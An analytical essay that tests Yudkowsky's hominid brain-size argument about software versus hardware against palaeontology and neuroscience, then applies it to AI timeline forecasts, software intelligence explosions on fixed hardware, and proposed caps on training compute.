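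The bones lay in a dark cave, more than 80 metres from today's entrances, and some researchers think that *Homo naledi* carried its dead there and buried them. Others reject the burial claim. Cofran and colleagues warn that the front of the brain may look enlarged only because of how it sits above the eye sockets, and a fold on the surface doesn't show how the neurons underneath connect.

*Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and made sophisticated tools with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's. These species show that some of the abilities that separate hominids from apes didn't require a brain four times larger. Neither left evidence of anything like farming or writing, so they can't show how much new wiring could achieve in a small brain.

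### Neurons and energy

Volume is a poor measure of hardware when the brains come from very different animals. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed the neuroscientist for Yudkowsky's institute. Her laboratory dissolves a brain into a soup of cell nuclei, one from each cell, stains them, and counts a sample under a microscope. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion (19%) are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer.

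An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of a human's but has only a third as many neurons.

Comparisons between primates are simpler because the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain size. If extinct hominids followed the same rule, a brain four times larger had about four times as many neurons, so brain volume is a reasonable measure of hardware.

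The brain's energy use also rises in proportion to its number of neurons. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011), estimated sugar use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's resting energy but makes up only 2% of its weight. It uses this much because it has so many neurons. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) disputes the usual explanation that each human neuron uses an unusually large amount of energy.

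### Whether a larger ape brain would have been enough

Yudkowsky's first argument is that strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain four-fold had been enough.

Organ size can change quickly. Gingerich estimated a rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which is over a thousand times faster than the long-run trend. If change had continued at that pace in one direction, the whole increase of 13 standard deviations would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could keep this up, since it would run out of genetic variation and food, but even at a hundredth of that rate the increase would have taken only about 220,000 years.

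So something other than the speed of evolution limited brain size, and poor wiring is only one possible cause. Selection enlarges a brain only if the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh its drawbacks, such as the need for more food. An *Australopithecus* with a brain of 1,300 ml might have been as clever as a human but unable to find enough food to survive. The slow growth therefore fits Yudkowsky's view that larger brains were not worth having until the wiring improved, but it fits equally well with the view that hominids couldn't sustain them until they had better food.

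His more modest conclusion is safer. Hominids became far more capable without their brains growing a hundredfold, so an increase that large can't have been necessary for an individual's abilities. This counts against the argument, which some people use to rule out rapid progress in AI, that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

### Why better wiring can make a brain grow

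The second argument starts from how an animal divides its energy among its brain, immune system and muscles. If an extra calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that moved energy out of the brain, until an extra calorie did equal good everywhere. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The brain could shrink and use less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concluded that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

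Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, a household may save electricity, or it may light rooms it used to leave dark and end up with a larger bill. A household that already has all the light it wants will save the money.

A small model makes the condition exact. Let B be the size of the brain, A the quality of its wiring, and c the cost of each unit of brain, measured in lost reproduction. The net benefit of the brain is

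(AB)^(1−θ) / (1−θ) − cB.

The number θ sets how quickly the returns to thinking diminish. At θ = 0 a second unit of thinking is worth as much as the first, and at higher values it is worth less and less. The best size is the one at which a little more brain adds as much benefit as cost:

A^(1−θ) × B^(−θ) = c

B = A^((1−θ)/θ) × c^(−1/θ)

Better wiring increases the optimal brain size if θ is below 1 and reduces it if θ is above 1. If θ is exactly 1, the optimal size stays the same and the animal thinks better.

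In the mutation example, A rises by about 5%. At θ = 0.5, the brain then grows until it uses about 21% of the original energy budget, and at θ = 2 it shrinks until it uses about 19.5%. Its energy use would fall to 19% only if extra thinking were worth nothing.

Yudkowsky's feedback between hardware and software depends on the same condition. In the model, a 1% improvement in wiring is worth 1% of (AB)^(1−θ), which grows with brain size only if θ is below 1. At θ = 0.5, an animal with a brain four times larger gets twice as much from the improvement. By the approximations in his spider footnote, the mutation that causes the improvement is then twice as likely to spread. Larger brains would speed up improvements in wiring, which would favour larger brains. This would fit the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found.

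### How much of the gain was software

Working backwards from brain size to wiring is much harder. The table lists six ways to get a four-fold larger brain in this model. The last column uses logarithms to divide the growth in AB, the total amount of effective thinking, between wiring and size. The shares are the same whichever is counted first, because A and B multiply.

| θ | Change in wiring | Change in cost | Growth in AB | Software's share |
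|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times better | none | 16-fold | 50% |
| 0.8 | 256 times better | none | 1,024-fold | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 times better | down 29% | 8-fold | 33% |
| 0.8 | 16 times better | down 43% | 64-fold | 67% |
| 0.5 | none | down 50% | 4-fold | 0% |
| 0.8 | none | down 67% | 4-fold | 0% |

When the cost stays the same, software's share equals θ. Yudkowsky's claim that software contributed most of the gain is then true only if θ is between 0.5 and 1, and nobody has measured θ for any hominid. When the cost falls, the share can be anything from zero up to θ. The four-fold figure is consistent with all six rows, so we can't use it to work out how much software contributed.

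The shares also don't account for improvements in software causing growth in hardware. In the first two rows, the brain would not have grown without better wiring, so one could credit software with the entire gain, including the part that came through hardware. A similar problem arises with computers, because a company may buy more chips when it has a better algorithm.

Yudkowsky concluded from the fossils that better wiring raised the value of a larger brain, though he didn't claim they showed the size of the returns. Even this qualitative conclusion assumes that brains had not simply become easier to sustain, or thinking more valuable for other reasons, and he didn't defend that assumption.

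A change in the environment has the same effect as a change in cost. If the benefit of thinking doubles because food becomes harder to find, the best brain size at θ = 0.5 quadruples with no change in wiring. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a far more detailed model, in which individuals grow a brain, a body and reproductive tissue, and use skills to get energy. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominid species when three things change: how often individuals face each kind of challenge, how quickly the returns to learning diminish, and how the skills of cooperating partners combine.

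Human-sized brains evolved in this model only when individuals often had to get food from a difficult environment by themselves and when the returns to learning diminished slowly. The second condition resembles a low θ. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' brains. Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to last.

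The detailed model also challenges the idea that brain size reflects a balance between benefits and drawbacks. Brains in the model grew larger without direct selection for brain size. Selection favoured fertility late in development, and brains grew larger too because the same course of growth produced both. The model may conflict with that idea less than it seems to, because its brains help individuals get the energy their reproductive tissue needs. A brain can be useful through its effects on other traits even if selection doesn't act directly on its size.

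The model succeeds partly because González-Forero used conditions chosen earlier to match each species. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compared its predictions with fossils and found a fairly good match along the path from *Homo habilis* to modern humans. The model also predicts the recent shrinkage of human brains, but the predicted loss is only about 20 grams and comes more than 100,000 years too early.

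### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's work supports the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. It has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. This suggests that human abilities might just reflect the larger number of neurons, in which case they are due mostly to hardware.

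Neuron counts can't establish that, because two brains with the same number of neurons may have very different connections, just as two computers with the same number of transistors may run very different programs. When she gave the interview, Herculano-Houzel was only beginning to study how the number of connections differs between humans and other species.

The elephant is also hard to explain by neuron numbers alone. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that elephants would have fewer neurons than humans. When they turned out to have three times as many, she concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits an animal's abilities. That may well be correct, but she adopted it after seeing the result. It also implies that both the number and the arrangement of neurons matter, and in this comparison the arrangement counts as part of the software.

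Researchers disagree about whether the arrangement of the human brain is special. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* quotes old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front that people use for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex (most of the cortex) and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports work by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others, who counted neurons instead and found no relative increase in humans. Both findings could be right, because a region can take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons.

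Development gives clearer evidence that humans are not just large apes. Cofran and colleagues note that human babies have brains about the size of an adult chimpanzee's or gorilla's, but that even at birth the inside of the human skull is shaped differently from an ape's at any age. So the way the human brain grows has changed, not only how long it grows. How much this change adds to human intelligence is unknown.

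### Cheaper brains

The last two rows of the table require that brains became much easier to supply with energy. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made this possible because cooked food yields more energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other primates from having more neurons than great apes, and that human ancestors somehow escaped this limit. Hubbe and Harvati likewise suspect that meat and cooking removed a constraint on brain growth.

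In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that living humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees after allowing for body size. Someone who uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest needs about 300 of them for the brain, and a chimpanzee-sized brain using the same energy per gram would need about 90. The extra brain tissue therefore uses around 210 kilocalories, roughly half of the surplus. Humans also need energy for frequent pregnancies and long childhoods, so the surplus doesn't show that the brain's energy needs came to limit reproduction only half as much.

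Help with childcare could have had a similar effect. Cofran and colleagues cite an estimate that an ape mother without help can't feed offspring whose brains will grow beyond about 700 ml. *Homo habilis* brains were mostly smaller than that and *Homo ergaster* brains larger, so the first growth phase may have started when others began to help mothers.

These explanations give wiring a somewhat smaller role, but not necessarily software in a broader sense. Hominids had to learn to control fire and copy the skill from one another. Cooking is a technique that made larger brains easier to fuel, much as better chip design makes computers cheaper. The timing also fits these explanations only loosely. Stone tools should have improved hominids' diet by letting them cut up carcasses, yet brains grew little for hundreds of thousands of years after the first tools.

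### Childbirth

A limit on head size would weaken Yudkowsky's argument in another way. If a larger head kills the mother or baby during birth, brains stop growing however useful a larger brain would be. The fourfold figure would then understate the value of extra hardware.

Yudkowsky raised this himself and doubted that modern humans are close to such a limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Skull measurements support him, since the average brain of Ice Age people was about 13% larger than today's. Most brain growth also happens after birth, so adults could have larger brains without newborns having much larger ones. Difficult births could still have made every increase a little harder to evolve, which would be a higher c in the model rather than an absolute limit.

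### Culture

Humans reached the Moon through the work of many people, so the achievement doesn't directly show how much more capable one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans pass on much more of what they learn. Yudkowsky discussed at length how these differences complicate any attempt to measure the benefit of better brain wiring. The more of the gap between the species we explain by language and population size, the less we can attribute to differences between individual brains.

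In his example, a thousand individuals who pass on 1% of their knowledge might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything might still do worse than a hundred million who pass on 1%. Most of the benefit would then come from starting to share knowledge at all, which a species can do only once. Better brains after that point would bring much smaller gains.

He gave two replies. The first is that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if a device copied skills directly from one brain to another, so individual ability has to matter too. Nobody can run this experiment. The second is that the printing press came long after speech and writing but was followed by even larger gains, which is odd if the first step brought most of the benefit. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the world also had many more people by the time printing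 arrived.

Culture is software under the definitions used here, because what people learn from others is a form of training data. Giving culture more credit therefore supports the general claim that software matters more than hardware, but undermines the specific claim about wiring.

Population growth weakens both claims. If 100,000 hominids were alive five million years ago (the real number is unknown) and eight billion people are alive today, the total volume of hominid brains has grown about 320,000-fold. The "mere factor of four" describes only the individual brain, just as chip performance leaves out how many chips a company buys. If progress is measured by what the whole species can do, the hardware has to include every brain.

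Timing helps a little to separate these causes. Throwing spears, tools with handles and shelters first appeared in the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, which had a much larger brain than its predecessors and lived long before populations became large. Larger brains and better wiring are therefore plausible causes of those advances. Farming, cities and science came within the last 12,000 years or so, when individual brains were no longer growing and changes in wiring had little time to spread, so culture and population must explain most of that progress.

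Brains have become smaller since the Ice Age, by about 11% on the averages in the table. Tattersall and colleagues think that language made this possible by giving people a way of thinking in symbols that needs less brain tissue. This corresponds to θ above 1 in the model. At θ = 1.2, for example, doubling the quality of the wiring shrinks the best brain by 11%. Yudkowsky also considered it plausible that more efficient thinking had recently begun to make brains smaller.

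The dates don't fit this explanation well. Tattersall and colleagues put the change to symbolic thinking at around 100,000 years ago, while the shrinkage seems to have happened within the last 10,000. A poorer diet, smaller bodies, or less need for each person to know everything could also explain it. If better software did cause the shrinkage, it would be an example of software replacing hardware, whereas the growth of the previous two million years shows at most that the two increased together.

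### Brain size among living people

People share nearly the same genetic instructions for wiring a brain, but their brains differ in size. Comparing people is therefore the closest available test of adding hardware while the software stays the same.

Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in brain size are associated with 9% of the variation in IQ scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation, or about 10%, larger than average would be expected to score 4.5 points higher. Brain size may not cause all of that difference, because good nutrition and few parasites in childhood could increase both brain size and IQ.

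He concluded only that a brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superhuman intelligence, because some people already have one, and that the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme ability, did not seem to need a brain even twice the usual size. Something other than volume made most of the difference, possibly wiring, education or both.

We can infer little from either conclusion about a four-fold increase. Four-fold growth is about 14 standard deviations, and extending the correlation that far would give a gain of a little over 60 IQ points. But IQ tests compare people with other people, and no one knows what a score would mean for an animal with a brain a quarter the size of a human's. The correlation also reflects small differences between brains that all developed to be about the size of a modern human's. An *Australopithecus* with human wiring would have had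 to fit the same abilities into 450 ml, and if some of them need more neurons than that volume can hold, it would have lost them altogether.

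## What the claim implies for forecasts and for limits on computing power

If better software keeps changing what a given amount of hardware can do, a graph of computing power can't show when AI will match people. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion at the end of his passage on brain size, calling it "entirely pointless" to predict the arrival of AI by extending Moore's law because "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". Several people have made such predictions, and some have held up better than his remark would suggest.

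### Forecasts from hardware

In his 1998 article, Moravec estimated that a program needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the human retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he put its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, performs about 10^14 FLOPs a second at ordinary precision. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but his date for the hardware was about right.

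In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a higher estimate of 10^16 calculations a second to imitate a brain, and predicted that $1,000 would buy this by about 2020. At ordinary precision, the RTX 5090 provides about 1/200 of the speed per dollar he predicted, though it is much faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. Kurzweil allowed extra time for software, which he expected to come largely from studying the brain, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. That date looks far more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 2005.

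Neither man foresaw how much computation training would take. They estimated the speed needed to run a humanlike program. The largest training runs now use about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, which would take a computer with the speed Moravec estimated about 160,000 years.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated training compute directly in a 2020 draft report. She based her estimates on several "biological anchors". The lowest treats a person's upbringing as a training run:

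10^15 FLOPs per second × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 FLOPs

Cotra's highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOPs, is an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted each anchor, projected chip prices, spending and software progress, and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for AI that would transform the economy.

Her method partly answers Yudkowsky's objection because it lets the compute threshold fall over time. She assumed that better software would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving every 16 months, but she chose a slower rate, partly because researchers tend to make the most progress on the tests they measure. At her rate, software becomes about 5 times as efficient in six years. If efficiency instead triples every year, which is the older central estimate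 for language models, it grows 729-fold over the same period.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's view that this underestimate may have made Cotra's date more than a decade too late. Ho thinks her most recent estimate is somewhere in the 2030s. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a forecaster who misjudges software can be badly wrong. But the mistake was in a growth rate, which can be measured at least roughly.

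### The 2021 argument over biological anchors

Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI became possible once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he thought they also use computation differently. He added that Moravec had used similar reasoning in a 1988 book to predict that a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010. Yudkowsky himself expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

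Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful for bounding the date, not for pinpointing it. How tightly they bound it depends on how fast compute grows. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the table shows how long compute would take to grow from one to the other at the rates given earlier.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Years from 10^24 to 10^41 |
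|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.49 | 98 |
| Training compute, including extra spending | 5 | 24 |
| Training compute and software | 15 | 14 |

Even a very uncertain estimate of the computing power required gives a fairly narrow range of dates while growth is this fast. This supports Karnofsky, but only while developers can keep multiplying their budgets. If spending levels off, the anchors can't narrow the date much beyond "some time in the next century".

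Training runs since then have shown that the lowest anchor isn't sufficient. The largest already use about 500 times that much computation, and AI still can't do everything an adult can. This doesn't show which of the higher anchors is right, or whether any is.

### What scaling laws made predictable

Scaling laws allow much more exact forecasts. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, its researchers used models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute to predict some of GPT-4's results, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions. They forecast its error in predicting text and its success rate on a set of programming problems. A graph of computing power was clearly useful to a developer who already had the algorithm.

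A scaling law describes one design trained in one way. It can't predict a new design as important as the Transformer, and it doesn't show how low the error must be before a model can do a particular job. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The error curve alone didn't show that this ability would appear.

Small experiments can mislead even about larger networks of the same kind. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho thinks that models' abilities rose in the year before his February 2026 review even though training compute grew little, and he suspects that better data was the reason. A forecast based only on compute would have missed that progress.

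### How extra hardware could start a chain reaction

Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware might do more than make AI arrive a few years sooner. He compared it to a uranium pile, where adding identical bricks raised the neutron multiplication factor, k, until the reaction sustained itself. Adding computers to a self-improving AI might work the same way, because a larger machine gains more from each improvement to its software.

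Suppose that each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, a single improvement eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

At k = 0.8 the total is 5, and at k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1.1 the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round of follow-ups alone adds 117 improvements. A system could therefore look unimpressive for a long time and then change abruptly after a modest increase in k.

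Yudkowsky worried that a careless group might get good early results and then rerun its program with a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He could not estimate how likely this was. He expected few systems to stay near the boundary for long, because a system that improved itself even slowly would also get better at improving itself.

His argument holds only if hardware raises the return on further improvements, and not just the system's present ability. The Transformer is one software improvement that helps more on larger machines, but a chain reaction would require a long series of such improvements, each of which the system could find for itself.

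### Forethought's case for an explosion on fixed hardware

The current debate is about whether AI could improve itself quickly without new hardware, which would be a software intelligence explosion. Forethought considers what would happen once AI can do every job in AI research. A company that can train a frontier model can already run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and will soon be able to run millions. If each copy matched a top researcher, the field's workforce would grow enormously. But the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

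In a simple model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. Later doublings need more papers because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the pace of further progress depends on how many more papers each doubling needs.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple each time | Months | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Months |
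|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, any number of doublings would fit within eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits before the eight months were up, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

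Doubling the initial hardware would halve every waiting time in the table but would not change the outcome. More hardware can turn fading into growth only if it also slows the rise in the number of papers needed, for example by making new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. Yudkowsky's tipping point therefore depends on the same scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

Forethought summarises the balance with a number r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling then takes

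2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The boundary is r = 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7 each later one takes 35% longer, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. At r = 3 each takes 37% less time, and progress would be limitless within three months if nothing else intervened. Even a feedback loop that fades could therefore bring a year of very rapid change.

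Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to include new abilities and post-training, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. It considers an explosion fairly likely in these conditions but isn't confident. The final range is consistent with either an explosion or no explosion, and much of it depends on judgement.

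### The bottleneck

Ho thinks estimates of r need two large corrections, one of which makes an explosion more likely. If software has improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the measured growth rate is about twice as high on a logarithmic scale, and so is r.

The other correction goes the opposite way. These estimates treat all software progress as the result of research, but some of it came from running the Transformer and other known algorithms on larger machines. An AI limited to fixed hardware would not get that part of the gain.

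In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, software efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs. If the same proportion applied to image recognition, its r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.75, which would change the conclusion from an explosion to a fade. This is a rough calculation. Nobody has shown that the proportion carries over, and the newer version of the paper has different totals.

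Forethought had anticipated this objection in 2025. It conceded that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that returns could diminish much faster once the scale stopped changing. It also suggested some ways round the problem:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- AI researchers could design experiments better and stop them as soon as the result is clear.
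- They could work on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions or tools for a finished model.

The formulas for the LSTM and the Transformer give some support to the first of these. Suppose better data makes both networks 12 times more efficient, as six years of data improvements did in the September 2026 experiment. Both then behave as if they had 12 times the compute, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 12^0.28, or about 2. Effective scale can therefore grow somewhat even on fixed hardware. But the effect is weak, and it depends on finding large gains that help every design.

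Ho grants that powerful algorithms may exist that work well at today's scale, but he suspects they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them. He also thinks better data might avoid the bottleneck. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence, and he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. These are his own views, not Epoch AI's.

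Training time could also slow the feedback, since a frontier model takes months to train. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion, not prevent it. If software became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. Delays of this kind can determine whether anyone has time to react. In the Chicago pile, for example, about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so it doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication factor k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

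### What Google has seen so far

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, gives some evidence from inside a laboratory. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI had automated some parts of the work but people were still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that month that the model had scored above the company's usual trend, and that Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

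AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Writing code faster speeds up only part of a research project. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before, because the other steps, such as waiting for experiments, are no faster.

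The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

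The two accounts are compatible. AI can contribute a great deal without speeding up overall progress if research is also getting harder, and four releases in five weeks may reflect a product decision. The report also came out before most of those releases. Neither account shows whether an explosion could happen on fixed hardware, because Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

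### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI limit the compute a developer may use to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, sets this limit at 10^24 FLOPs. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model trained at the limit would then be as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOPs today, about half the size of the largest current runs. The treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms, although the proposal acknowledges that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

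In August 2026 notes for Forethought on scale-dependent algorithms, Tillman argues that a cap would work better than a three-fold software gain each year would imply. If most software gains appear only as training runs grow, stopping that growth also slows software progress. With a doubling every 13 months, five years of progress would raise the capped model to the equivalent of only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. Even that may be an overestimate, because the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the move to the Transformer, which developers have already made. There would also be less need to police research, which is much harder to monitor than a large data centre.

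Developers could still make some progress under a cap on computing power. They could distil a small model from a larger one built before the cap and stay well within the limit. They could also keep improving post-training if the improvements need little compute.

The same reasoning counts against the opposite policy, which is to let compute grow while holding back algorithms. *AI 2040*, another proposal that Tillman discusses, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. But an undiscovered algorithm becomes more valuable as machines grow. If its advantage rose with compute as steeply as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a million-fold increase would multiply that advantage by

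(10^6)^0.28 ≈ 48.

An algorithm that gives a 3-fold gain today would give a more than 140-fold gain in 2035, and researchers would be very unlikely to miss it. Larger machines might also make new kinds of algorithm worth trying.

Tillman is fairly cautious about these implications. The best evidence concerns the error in predicting text, which matters only as a means to useful abilities. Tillman thinks it rather likely that the gains from reinforcement learning also depend strongly on scale, but has no conclusive evidence. If they don't, the policy conclusions are weaker. Better data also complicates the claim, since some of its gains shrink as compute grows.

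The past also does not show how much software could improve on fixed hardware in future. Progress at a constant scale was slower than people had thought, which suggests that it would be slow again. But if each scale has its own algorithms to discover, those at a larger scale could bring much larger gains than any that researchers have explored so far. A freeze on hardware at 10^32 FLOPs might then leave more room for a software explosion than a freeze at 10^27.
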